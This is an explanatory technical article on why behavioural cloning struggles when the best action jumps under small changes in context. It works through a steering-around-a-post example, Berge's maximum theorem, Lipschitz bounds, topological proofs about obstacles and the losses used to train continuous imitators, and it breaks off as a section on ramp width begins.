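# Why behavioural cloning breaks down when the optimal action jumps under small changes in context

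## What are behavioural cloning, reward, value and policy?

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by copying an expert, who may be a person or another program. A computer records the information the expert had and the action the expert took, and a learning algorithm fits a function, called the imitator, that maps the information to the action. Engineers train robots, cars and language models this way. One weakness is that the method can struggle when a tiny change in circumstances reverses the best action. A function that varies smoothly cannot switch abruptly between the two actions, and its outputs in between may be worse than either. Researchers disagree about how many real failures this explains.

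A vehicle is driving towards a post directly ahead, and it can pass equally well on the left or the right. If the post were ten centimetres further right, passing on the left would be better because there would be slightly more room, and if it were ten centimetres further left, passing on the right would be better. Steering halfway between the two manoeuvres means driving straight on, which hits the post in all three cases.

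The same kind of jump occurs with simulated vehicles. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026) used a controller as the expert. It plans a separate path for every combination of sides on which it could pass the obstacles ahead (sixteen for four obstacles) and compares their costs. They kept the vehicle and one obstacle still and moved a second obstacle away from the first. When the gap was somewhere between 3.22 and 3.54 metres, the lowest-cost plan switched from passing the first obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, through the gap. The vehicle needs 3.4 metres, including its safety margin. A path on one side of an obstacle cannot be shifted gradually to the other side without crossing the obstacle, so there is no sensible compromise between the two plans.

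### From context to regret

The *context* is everything the policy receives before it acts, such as a camera image or a prompt. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) often distinguish the full state of the world from an observation, which may leave part of it out. In the post example, a single number $c$ is enough context. It is the post's distance in metres to the right of the vehicle's line, and is negative when the post is to the left.

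The *action* $a$ is a steering command between −1 and 1. At −1 the vehicle passes to the left of the post, at +1 it passes to the right, and at 0 it goes straight ahead.

A *policy* is a rule that turns contexts into actions. A deterministic policy gives one action, $a = \pi(c)$, while a stochastic policy gives a probability $\pi(a \mid c)$ for each action, and the vehicle draws one at random according to those probabilities. The best policy for this problem is to go left if the post is to the right, go right if it is to the left, and toss a coin if it is dead centre.

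The *reward* $r(c,a)$ is a number that measures how good an action was in its context. For posts within half a metre of the centre, this invented formula fits the story:

$$r(c,a) = -\,c\,a \;-\; 10\,(1-a^2)$$

The first part is the extra room on the wider side. When the post is to the right, $c$ is positive and steering left earns $c$. The second part is the damage, which is zero for a full swing to either side and 10 for driving straight into the post. A real reward would be more complicated, but this one has no jumps, so moving the post slightly changes the reward of any given steering command only slightly.

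The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over a run,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the vehicle meets three posts and earns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Its return is 0.4 without discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and 0.361 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With only one post, the return is simply the reward. Since luck may enter, what people usually compare is the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$.

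The *action value* $Q$ is the expected total reward from taking a given action now and acting optimally afterwards, and the *optimal value* $V$ is the action value of the best action:

$$Q(c,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(c,a) + \gamma V(c')\,\big], \qquad V(c) = \max_a Q(c,a)$$

Here $c'$ is the next context. (Santana also defines an action value for an arbitrary policy, where later actions come from that policy instead of the best one.) Nothing comes after a single post, so $Q = r$. Steering left is then worth $c$ and steering right is worth $-c$. Every action in between is worse than the better of the two, so $V(c) = |c|$.

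*Regret* is the reward lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one, $V(c) - Q(c,a)$.

| Steering | Reward, post 10 cm to the right | Regret | Reward, post 10 cm to the left | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (−1) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Straight (0) | −10 | 10.1 | −10 | 10.1 |
| Right (+1) | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Near the point where the best action switches, the two competing actions are by definition almost equally good, so a policy that picks the wrong one loses very little reward. It loses much more by picking an action between the two.

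The single-post example is a *contextual bandit*, a one-step problem in which a context arrives, the policy acts, a reward follows and the episode ends. The action does not influence which context comes next. Most of the argument about jumps needs only this setting, because the optimal action flips, and missing the flip lowers the reward, within a single decision. In a longer task, the same reasoning applies at each step with $Q$ in place of $r$. Longer tasks also introduce compounding error, in which one mistake leads the vehicle into contexts that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes further mistakes.

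### Cloning as supervised learning

Supervised learning fits a function to examples that come with the right answer attached. In behavioural cloning the examples are contexts and the right answers are the expert's actions. Given $N$ recorded pairs $(c_i, a_i)$ and a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the algorithm looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(a_i, \pi_\theta(c_i)\big)$$

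where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's output is from what the expert did. The reward appears nowhere in this formula. That is a large part of the method's appeal, since for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. It also means that cloning takes the expert's competence on trust.

Two losses cover most uses, and *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, gives both. For continuous actions such as steering, the usual choice is squared error, $\|\pi_\theta(c) - a\|^2$. If the expert steered left at −1, outputs of −0.9, 0 and +1 give losses of 0.01, 1 and 4. For discrete actions such as a choice among buttons, the usual choice is log-loss, $-\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$. The loss is 0.22 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Minimising the total log-loss makes the whole set of demonstrations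 as probable as possible under the policy, because that probability is a product over the examples and its negative logarithm is the sum of their log-losses.

Log-loss is equivalent to squared error when the policy outputs a bell curve over steering commands, with centre $\mu$ and a fixed width $\sigma$. The log-loss of the expert's action $a$ is then $(a-\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Training with squared error therefore amounts to assuming that the expert's actions in a given context scatter around one centre, but at the post they scatter around two.

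Histories of behavioural cloning usually start with *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), which describes a road-following neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version learned from 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the correct steering direction. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) then reported that the network could learn to drive from a person's responses in under five minutes. Even the first version had trouble when there were two good directions. Pomerleau noted that at a fork in the road it might output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and that the steering often swung back and forth between them.

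Cloning is now a standard part of training large robot models. The course slides for Stanford's *Imitation Learning* (2026) list Physical Intelligence's π0.6, NVIDIA's GR00T, Figure's Helix and the openly available OpenVLA, as well as two driving models, Waymo's EMMA and Wayve's LINGO-2. All six are generative policies, which model a distribution over actions and sample from it. Simpler policies that output one action are still in use. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, using squared error for steering and a similar loss for throttle and brake. Kieto reports observing the network drive for hours without a collision, though on roads with no other traffic.

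Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations, which are answers written by people or stronger models, fits the same definition. The context is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the loss is log-loss. Stanford's slides use next-word prediction to introduce learning a distribution over robot actions.

### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A function is *continuous* if its output changes by as little as one likes whenever the change in its input is small enough. Continuity alone sets no limit on how steep the function may be. The *Lipschitz constant* does: it is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input,

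$$L = \sup_{c \neq c'} \frac{|f(c) - f(c')|}{|c - c'|}$$

where "sup" is the least upper bound, the ceiling that the ratio never exceeds.

Moving the post by one centimetre changes the reward of any steering command by at most 0.01, so the reward has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as a function of the post's position in metres. The optimal value $|c|$ has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The best action has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from +1 when the post is slightly to the left to −1 when it is slightly to the right. Moving the post from five centimetres left to five centimetres right changes the action by 2 for a change of 0.1 in the input, a ratio of 20. The ratio is 200 at half a centimetre to either side and 2,000 at half a millimetre, and it grows without limit as the distance shrinks.

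Suppose instead that the vehicle's policy has a Lipschitz constant of 10. It steers at $-10c$ while the post is within ten centimetres of the centre, and fully to the correct side beyond that. With the post five centimetres to the right, it outputs −0.5, which is in the correct direction but only half the necessary swing, and its reward is about −7.5. Any policy with constant $L$ needs a strip of contexts at least $2/L$ wide to get from +1 to −1, and inside that strip it does not steer far enough to avoid the post. A steeper policy narrows the strip but cannot remove it. An ordinary neural network that outputs a single action is a continuous function, and *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) observes that such networks take every intermediate value between the training examples on either side of a jump.

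Continuity helps on most of the road. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau deliberately built it into the training of a network with thirty output units, each standing for one steering direction. Training the network to switch on only the correct unit would have required quite different outputs for two slightly shifted views of the same road. He instead trained it to produce a smooth hill of activity centred on the correct direction, so that similar views required similar outputs, and he thought this made the task easier to learn. Some of the theory also relies on smoothness. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that an expert who always gives the same action in the same context can satisfy one of the smoothness conditions behind its error bounds, but the argument requires a bound on the expert's Lipschitz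 constant, and the best driver at the post has no such bound.

### What the loss measures and what the user wants

Someone who clones a driver wants a vehicle that drives well, meaning that it collects a high return, but the training procedure minimises a distance between actions. *Ratatouille* explicitly states the hope that a policy which reliably reproduces expert-like actions will also behave like the expert. A policy that matched the expert's actions perfectly would earn the same return. Trained policies do not match perfectly, so their return depends on which errors remain.

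With the post ten centimetres to the right again, the expert steers left at −1. One imitator outputs 0 and another outputs +1. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, so the first is the much better copy by the training loss. But the first hits the post, for a regret of 10.1, while the second goes round the other side, for a regret of 0.2. Log-loss also ignores how much reward a wrong action loses. If two policies each give left a probability of 0.8, and one gives the remaining 0.2 to straight while the other gives it to right, both have the same log-loss, 0.22. The first has an expected reward of −1.92 and the second has 0.06.

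Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Much Ado About Noising* that any action leading to good performance will do in control, whether or not the expert would have taken it. Kieto also warns that a low error on recorded expert actions does not establish that a policy can drive, but for a different reason, which is that small errors compound over a long run. At the post there is only one decision, so errors have had no time to compound. We don't yet know what share of real failures comes from jumps like this one, where a modest error in the action leads to a large regret.

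## Why can the best action jump when the reward is smooth?

A cleaner version of the post example makes the mathematics easier to follow. Let the context be a number $x$ and the action a number $a$, both between −1 and 1, and let the reward be

$$r(x,a) = a^2 + xa$$

This is still the post in different units. Put $x = -c/10$, multiply by 10 and subtract 10, and the earlier reward comes back.

For a fixed context, the reward is a parabola in $a$ that opens upwards. Its lowest point is at $a = -x/2$, and it rises from there towards both ends of the range, so the best action must be one of the ends. The action $a = 1$ earns $1 + x$ and the action $a = -1$ earns $1 - x$. Hence

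$$\pi^*(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x), \qquad V(x) = \max(1+x,\; 1-x) = 1 + |x|$$

At $x = 0$ the two ends tie, and an expert may pick either.

| Context $x$ | Reward of −1 | Reward of 0 | Reward of +1 | Best action | $V(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 or +1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 |

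The optimal value is continuous but has a kink at $x = 0$, where its slope changes from −1 to 1. As with the post, the best action jumps there even though the reward is smooth. The action halfway between the two ends gives zero reward in every context.

As the context moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the reward peak at the left end of the action range gradually falls from 1.1 to 0.9, while the peak at the right end gradually rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The best action is the location of the higher peak, so it jumps from the left end to the right end when the two heights cross.

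### What a continuous reward guarantees

The optimal value $V$ cannot jump. Suppose the context moves slightly from $x$ to $x'$. The action that was best at $x$ is still available at $x'$ and earns almost the same reward, so $V$ cannot suddenly drop. By the same argument from $x'$ to $x$, it cannot suddenly rise either. If no action's reward changes faster than $L$ per unit of context, neither does $V$. The argument does not extend to the best action itself, because two actions can be far apart and still earn nearly the same reward.

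Claude Berge proved the general result in 1959, and *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) gives a modern statement of it. The theorem has two conditions. The reward must be continuous in context and action together, and the set of available actions must be compact (for a set of numbers, closed and bounded) and must itself vary continuously with the context. A fixed range such as −1 to 1 meets the second condition. Then $V$ is continuous, and the set of optimal actions

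$$A^*(x) = \{a : r(x,a) = V(x)\}$$

is compact and "upper semi-continuous". With a fixed compact range of actions, upper semi-continuity amounts to the set having a closed graph. That means that if some contexts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ approach $x$, and their optimal actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ approach $a$, then $a$ is optimal at $x$.

In the example, the graph of $A^*$ consists of two horizontal segments, one at −1 for $x \le 0$ and one at +1 for $x \ge 0$. Both include their endpoint at $x = 0$, so the graph is closed. A deterministic optimal policy selects one action from $A^*(x)$ at each $x$, and Berge's theorem does not guarantee that a continuous selection exists. None exists here, because any selection must output −1 for $x < 0$ and +1 for $x > 0$.

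Because the graph is closed, the best action can jump only at a context where at least two actions tie for optimal. If the best action approaches one value as the context nears $x_0$ from the left and a different value as it nears $x_0$ from the right, both values must be optimal at $x_0$.

One way to rule out ties is for the reward to be strictly concave in the action, meaning that a mixture of two actions always earns more than the same mixture of their rewards. If two actions tied for best, the action halfway between them would beat both, which is a contradiction. A textbook case comes from Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. Two companies make the same good, and the price falls as their combined output rises. With outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$, a price of $p_0 - \alpha(q_1+q_2)$ and a cost of $m$ per unit, the first company's profit is strictly concave in $q_1$, and its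 best output is

$$q_1 = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{p_0 - m - \alpha q_2}{2\alpha}\right\}$$

For every extra unit its rival makes, the company makes half a unit less, until it stops producing. Its policy has a kink at that point but never jumps.

The best action can still jump when the reward is concave but not strictly concave. Salas also considers a decision-maker who picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $-xy$, which is the same as maximising a reward of $xy$. The best $y$ is 0 when $x$ is negative and 1 when $x$ is positive, and at $x = 0$ every $y$ is equally good. Although the best action jumps, choosing an intermediate action near the jump loses very little reward. At $x = 0.01$, choosing $y = 0.5$ loses 0.005, whereas in the worked example, choosing $a = 0$ at $x = 0.01$ loses 1.01. A jump always requires a tie between actions, but it is dangerous for a smooth imitator only when the tied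 actions are separate peaks in the reward with a valley between them.

Salas adds a second person to the $xy$ problem, the leader, who chooses $x$ first and wants to minimise $|x| + y$. The follower, who then picks $y$, has a continuous optimal value by Berge's theorem, but the quantity the leader wants to minimise jumps from about 0 to about 1 as $x$ passes zero. If the follower breaks the tie at $x = 0$ in the leader's favour, the leader's best choice is $x = 0$. If the follower breaks it against the leader, the leader has no best choice, because moving a negative $x$ closer to zero always lowers $|x| + y$ further. A continuous optimal value is therefore guaranteed only for the person doing the maximising. If an expert is scored by a different reward from the one the expert maximises, the score may jump wherever the expert's action does.

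### The slope of the optimal value

The kink in $V$ follows from the envelope theorem. In the version that Border (2015), in *Classical Envelope Theorem*, sets out, the reward has a continuous derivative with respect to the context and the best action varies continuously. $V$ is then continuously differentiable, with slope

$$V'(x) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\big(x, \pi^*(x)\big)$$

When the context changes slightly, the best action may change too, but near a maximum a small change in action has no first-order effect on the reward. To first order, the reward changes only because of the context's direct effect on it.

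Differentiating $a^2 + xa$ with respect to $x$ gives $a$, so in the worked example the slope of $V$ is the best action, which is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. Border's assumption of a continuous best action fails at zero, but Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, proved that the formula holds wherever $V$ has a derivative, for any set of choices, including a set of buttons or routes.

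Where actions tie, John Danskin's 1967 theorem gives the slope of $V$ in each direction as the largest rate of increase among the tied actions. Moving right from $x = 0$, the reward for action +1 rises at rate 1 and the reward for action −1 falls at rate 1, so $V$ rises at rate 1. Moving left, the roles swap and $V$ again rises at rate 1, so $V$ has a kink at $x = 0$.

Border's result also implies that if the reward is smooth and $V$ has a kink, the best action cannot vary continuously there. But the best action can also jump where $V$ has no kink. If the reward were $a^2$ in every context, −1 and 1 would always tie for best, so an expert could switch between them arbitrarily while $V$ stayed flat at 1.

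### Where the ties come from

The simplest source of jumps is a choice between discrete options. Suppose a commuter can take the train or the bus, and the value of each varies continuously with the traffic. The best choice is the option with the higher value, so it switches where the two values cross. There is no option between a train and a bus, so any deterministic policy that uses both must jump somewhere. A language model's choice of the next word is also discrete. A policy can still give each option a score or probability that varies smoothly, so that only the final selection jumps.

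A moving obstacle can create a tie between continuous actions, just as the post does. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) simulated a car on a straight path while another vehicle approached from the left at constant speed. If the car is far enough ahead, it should accelerate and pass first. If it is behind, it should brake and yield. Keeping a steady speed, which lies between these two actions, risks a collision. So the best acceleration jumps as the car's starting position changes, even though the car follows the same path either way.

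In bang-bang control, the best action is always at one of its limits. This happens when the reward is linear in the action, say $s(x)\,a$ for some continuous function $s$. The largest allowed action is then best when $s(x)$ is positive and the smallest when it is negative, so the best action jumps wherever $s$ changes sign. Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, study a retiree who draws on a pension pot. At each date the retiree withdraws an amount between a minimum and a maximum and divides the rest among investments. The pot changes continuously with these decisions, but the optimal withdrawal rule they computed has a bang-bang structure. If the reward is linear in the withdrawal near the jump, the ties there are mild, as in Salas's $xy$ problem, because a withdrawal halfway between the limits earns a reward halfway between theirs.

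A fixed cost can make ordering only part of what is needed wasteful. Suppose a shop is short of $x$ hundred crates and orders $a$ hundred. The remaining mismatch costs $(x-a)^2$, and any delivery costs a fee of 1. Ordering nothing costs $x^2$ and ordering exactly $x$ costs 1, so the shop should order nothing until the shortage reaches one hundred crates, and then order all of them. At that point, ordering half would cost 1.25, while ordering all or nothing would cost 1, because the shop would pay the full fee and still have a shortage. The fee makes the reward discontinuous in the action, which violates Berge's first condition. The optimal value, $-\min(x^2, 1)$, is still continuous because the reward of each fixed order varies continuously with the shortage.

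Physical contact has a similar effect through thresholds in the mechanics. Suppose a robot pushes a heavy block that stays put until the force $a$ exceeds 1, and then slides a distance $a - 1$. Let each unit of sliding be worth $x$, and let the effort cost $a^2/2$:

$$r(x,a) = x \max(0,\, a-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$$

This reward is continuous. If the robot pushes hard enough to move the block, its best force is $a = x$, which earns $x^2/2 - x$. That beats doing nothing only when $x$ is above 2, so the best force jumps from 0 to 2 at $x = 2$. At that point, a force of 1 uses half a unit of effort without moving the block.

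A change of subgoal can cause a jump even without an obstacle or threshold nearby. For example, a robot arm may have to fetch either of two cups. When the cups are equally far away, reaching left and reaching right are equally good, and a small shift of the arm makes one of them better. The two peaks are in $Q$, which includes later rewards, while the immediate reward may not depend on the direction of the first movement at all.

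### Why no continuous policy can pass on both sides

Some jumps can't be avoided even by accepting a policy slightly worse than the best one. Zou and colleagues studied a vehicle that has to stay out of an obstacle and reach a goal area within a time limit $T$, where the context is the vehicle's state and the action is its control. They proved that, under conditions that many driving and robotics problems meet, no continuous policy can safely send some vehicles round the left of the obstacle and their neighbours round the right.

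In their proof, the *reachable tuple* of a policy is the set of all combinations of state and time that the vehicle passes through from any permitted start. They call a set *contractible* if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the safe region. (Topologists normally use the word for a stronger property.) The loop is like a rubber band lying on a table, which can shrink to a point unless it goes round a post.

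1. Suppose that the vehicle's dynamics and the policy have finite Lipschitz constants, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$. The velocity of the state under the policy then has a constant of at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)$. A standard theorem on differential equations gives exactly one trajectory from each start, and that trajectory varies continuously with the start. Two vehicles that set off close enough together stay close for the whole run.

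2. Suppose also that the policy is safe from every start and always ends in the goal area, and that the goal area is contractible. Take any loop in the reachable tuple and let every point on it run forward under the policy until time $T$. The loop may stretch and bend, but it cannot tear, and it never touches the obstacle. It ends up inside the goal area, where one can shrink it to a point. The reachable tuple of such a policy is therefore contractible.

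3. Now consider an optimal plan that passes the obstacle on the right from start A and on the left from start B, with a line of permitted starts between them. Follow the trajectory from A to its end, cross the goal area to the end of B's trajectory, go back along that trajectory to B, and return along the line of starts to A. This loop goes round the obstacle, so one cannot shrink it without crossing the obstacle.

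4. If a policy with a finite Lipschitz constant followed this plan safely, its reachable tuple would have to be contractible by step 2, but step 3 shows that it is not. So no such policy exists. A continuous policy that goes right from A and left from B must hit the obstacle or miss the goal from some start in between.

A continuous policy can avoid this by always passing the obstacle on the same side, though some starts then require a long detour. Even that is impossible if the permitted starts surround the obstacle and the goal area is an ordinary patch of free ground. A ring of starts then forms a loop around the obstacle, and a safe continuous policy would carry that loop into the goal area, where it could be shrunk to a point. A loop around an obstacle can't be shrunk to a point without crossing the obstacle, so no continuous policy solves such a problem, as Zou and colleagues prove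 in their second theorem.

The proof covers deterministic policies that act on the current state alone, and it needs an obstacle that can trap a loop. A pillar does this, but a ball hanging in mid-air does not, because the loop can slide over the top. (Jumps can still be unavoidable around a ball, but a proof would have to use spheres in place of loops.)

The theorem also doesn't show how many starts go wrong, and in Zou and colleagues' simulations very few did. They started a car one centimetre to the left of the centre line, exactly on it, and one centimetre to the right. A continuous policy failed only from starts within a band less than a centimetre wide. A test with random starts had missed these failures, and the continuous policy's average return was comparable to that of a policy that could jump. A real mobile robot with a continuous policy also hit a central obstacle when it started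 from the middle, but avoided it when it started from the side.

Chen and Dang's convergence theorem is consistent with this explanation. They trained neural networks directly on the objective, not on an expert's actions, and proved that as the networks and the training sample grow, the best result found converges in probability to the true optimum, even if the optimal policy jumps. Their main condition about jumps is that, under the optimal policy, the pension pot has zero probability of landing exactly on a switching boundary at a decision date. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible network, which can't be guaranteed in practice. The theorem does show that a jump need not reduce average reward much if the network can become steep enough and few contexts fall in the steep part, but a small average loss is not enough reassurance where a single collision is unacceptable.

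### When the task changes

In these examples the physical situation changed, but changing a parameter that describes the task can also cause a jump. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) train one policy for a whole family of tasks by giving it a list of numbers that describes the current reward or dynamics. They expect similar tasks to usually have similar best policies, with occasional abrupt changes, which they illustrate with an agent that moves around a grid at a fixed speed.

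In one example, the reward is $c$ times the agent's horizontal position. The agent should go right when $c$ is positive and left when it is negative, so the best policy jumps at $c = 0$. The jump is mild because every route earns zero reward at $c = 0$, and when $c$ is close to 0 the agent loses little by going the wrong way or standing still.

The other illustration changes the dynamics. A reward of 10 lies in an upper room behind a treadmill that pushes the agent back, and a reward of 1 lies in a lower room with nothing in the way. An agent that is faster than the treadmill should go up, and a slower one should go down. If only total reward matters, not time, $V$ itself jumps from 1 to 10 when the agent's speed passes the treadmill's. The value of going up is 10 for an agent slightly faster than the treadmill and 0 for one slightly slower. This value is discontinuous in the speed, so Berge's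 theorem does not apply. A faster agent that wrongly goes down loses 9, and a slower agent that wrongly goes up loses 1. The rule that a wrong choice near the boundary loses little reward does not hold here because it depends on action values being continuous.

Discounting fixes this because the crossing takes longer as the two speeds approach each other, so the discounted value of the upper reward falls towards zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, 10 units of reward after a delay of 22 steps are worth slightly less than 1 unit now. The agent should therefore give up on the treadmill while it is still slightly faster than the treadmill, at the speed where the two options have equal value.

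Changes in the reward are generally less likely to make $V$ jump than changes in the dynamics. Ingebrand and colleagues note that for any fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the reward coefficients $c$, so doubling $c$ doubles the return. The optimal value is the maximum over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so it can have kinks but no jumps. There is no such argument for changes in the dynamics, such as a change in the speed of a treadmill.

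Ingebrand and colleagues describe the best policy as piecewise continuous in the task, with sparse discontinuities. They concede that one could contrive exceptions, but report that they have not seen any in practice. They are judging from experience and did not measure how common abrupt changes are.

### Is the value still smooth in longer tasks?

In a longer task the best action maximises $Q$, and a smooth reward at each step is not enough to make $Q$ smooth, because small differences at the start can grow. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning and optimal control*, worked out how rough the value of a fixed policy can become. Let $L$ bound the factor by which the distance between two contexts can grow per step, and let the reward change by at most $C$ per unit of context. After $n$ steps, two starts a distance $d$ apart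 are at most $L^n d$ apart, so their values differ by at most

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n C L^n d = \frac{C\,d}{1-\gamma L} \qquad \text{if } \gamma L < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 1.05$, the value can be about 18 times as steep as the reward. With $L = 1.2$ the sum diverges, and all that survives is a weaker property called Hölder continuity, in which values differ by at most a constant times $d^{\beta}$, with

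$$\beta = \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln L}$$

In this case $\beta$ is about 0.58, so bringing two contexts a hundred times closer together reduces the upper bound on the difference between their values only about fourteenfold. The value still has no jumps, but its slope may be infinite in places.

The value function can be jagged at every scale, not just steep in places. In an example from Harder and Peitz, the context is a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that moves to $4x(1-x)$ at each step, and the reward is $x$. Both functions are simple polynomials, but for any discount factor of at least one half, the value function has no slope at any point.

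These results hold for a policy whose actions and rewards vary continuously, and a policy that jumps can break them even in one step. In the worked example, a policy that switches from −1 to +1 at $x = 0.2$ earns 0.8 just before the switch and 1.2 just after it. The optimal value avoids this jump because the optimal policy switches only where both actions are equally good. In a deterministic system, we can show this by fixing each sequence of actions in advance, so that the actions don't depend on the context. If $L$ and $C$ hold for every action, each sequence's total reward obeys the bound above. The optimal value $V$ is the maximum of these totals, and a maximum varies no faster than the steepest function it is taken over. So when $\gamma L < 1$, $V$ has a finite Lipschitz constant however often the best action jumps.

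Harder and Peitz proved that adding a little Gaussian noise at each step makes the value of a fixed policy differentiable, provided that the reward is bounded and differentiable. Such noise would smooth the part of $Q$ that comes from future rewards, but the best action could still jump. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q$, and a small change in context can still change which of two smooth peaks is higher.

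Economists often want the optimal value to be differentiable, but the usual conditions that guarantee this are restrictive. Oyama (2013), in *On the Differentiability of the Value Function*, proves differentiability for multi-step problems, assuming that the reward is concave in the context and action together and that the best action remains available when the context shifts slightly. Taking a maximum over smooth functions can only create kinks that point downwards, like the one in $1 + |x|$. A concave function can only have kinks that point upwards, like the ridge of a roof, so a value function that is both concave and a maximum of this kind has no kinks. The reward for steering round a post fails the concavity condition because it has two peaks with a valley between them.

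## What does a cloned policy do at the jump?

In the worked example, the expert outputs −1 for negative $x$ and +1 for positive $x$. A network that copies this expert must go from −1 to +1 near zero, and how it does so depends partly on the loss.

Let $a$ be the expert's action in context $x$ and $y$ the imitator's output. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-y)^2 \mid x\big] = \operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] - y\big)^2$$

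The imitator cannot change the first part, and the second is zero when $y$ equals the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[a \mid x]$. Suppose the imitator cannot distinguish between a group of contexts near the boundary, and that the expert chose +1 in 70% of them and −1 in the rest. Outputting the mean, 0.4, gives an expected squared error of 0.84, while outputting +1 gives 1.2, so training favours an action that the expert never took.

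This argument alone does not produce an average in the worked example. At each $x$ other than zero, the expert always takes the same action, so the conditional mean is that action, and a learner with unlimited data and no restriction on the shape of its policy would reproduce the jump. The learner averages when something forces it to treat contexts on both sides of the jump alike. Continuity does this, because a continuous policy must pass through every action between −1 and +1.

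### The ramp and its action error

The simplest continuous imitator is a ramp of half-width $w$. It outputs $x/w$ when $x$ lies between $-w$ and $w$, and agrees with the expert everywhere else. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, its mean squared action error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-w}^{w}\left(1-\frac{|x|}{w}\right)^2 dx = \int_0^w \left(1-\frac{x}{w}\right)^2 dx = \frac{w}{3}$$

For $w = 0.1$ the error is 0.033. One context in ten falls on the ramp, where the imitator outputs actions that earn less than the expert's, and the imitator makes no error on the other nine.

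No policy with a Lipschitz constant of $1/w$ can do better. If such a policy crosses zero at $x = t$, with $t$ no larger than $w$, its error is at least $\frac{w}{3}\big(1 + 3t^2/w^2\big)$, which is smallest at $t = 0$. A network limited in steepness and trained with squared error therefore does best when the middle of its ramp is on the switching boundary.

Making the ramp steeper lowers the average error but not the largest one. Just to the right of zero, the expert outputs +1 and the ramp outputs almost 0, so the error is almost 1 whatever $w$ is. Many neural networks are built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function $\max(0, z)$. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2017) notes more generally that such networks can approximate a function with jumps as closely as one likes on average, but not at every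 point.

### Absolute error and classification

The conditional median minimises absolute error. Raising $y$ slightly moves it closer to the expert actions above it and further from those below it by the same amount, so this reduces the expected error when more than half the probability lies above $y$. In the group of contexts with the 70–30 split, the median is +1, so an imitator trained with absolute error would output an action the expert takes, while one trained with squared error outputs 0.4.

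Training with absolute error prevents the network from averaging over contexts it cannot tell apart, but a continuous policy would still have a ramp at the jump. The mean absolute error of the ramp is $w/2$, and among all policies of the same steepness, the ramp centred on zero minimises this loss too.

The choice of loss is still unsettled in robotics. OpenVLA, a language model adapted to control robot arms, originally produced each movement as a string of discrete tokens and was trained with log-loss. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, which ends in a small ReLU network that outputs continuous actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recounts that the loss changed to absolute error at the same time, and that the new model had higher success rates on simulated and real tasks. For a fixed instruction, the output of this type of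 network cannot jump as the camera image changes. Its success suggests that ramps were not severely harmful on these tasks, but OpenVLA-OFT differs from OpenVLA in several other ways, so the gain cannot be credited to the loss alone.

Classification allows a jump. Log-loss trains a continuous score $s(x)$, and the imitator outputs +1 where the score is positive and −1 elsewhere. It errs by switching in slightly the wrong place, say at $x = \delta$ instead of zero. Its squared error is 4 for contexts between 0 and $\delta$, so its mean squared error is $2\delta$. A classifier that switches at 0.017 therefore has about the same mean squared error as the ramp with $w = 0.1$, although it chooses the wrong side in less than 1% of contexts. If the imitator samples from its probabilities instead of taking the more likely action, it sometimes chooses the wrong side within a strip of contexts, but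 it still outputs either +1 or −1.

### How wide is the ramp?

A network needs very little to make a steep ramp in one dimension. Two ReLU units are enough:

$$\pi_w(x) = \frac{\max(0,\,x+w) - \max(0,\,x-w)}{w} - 1$$

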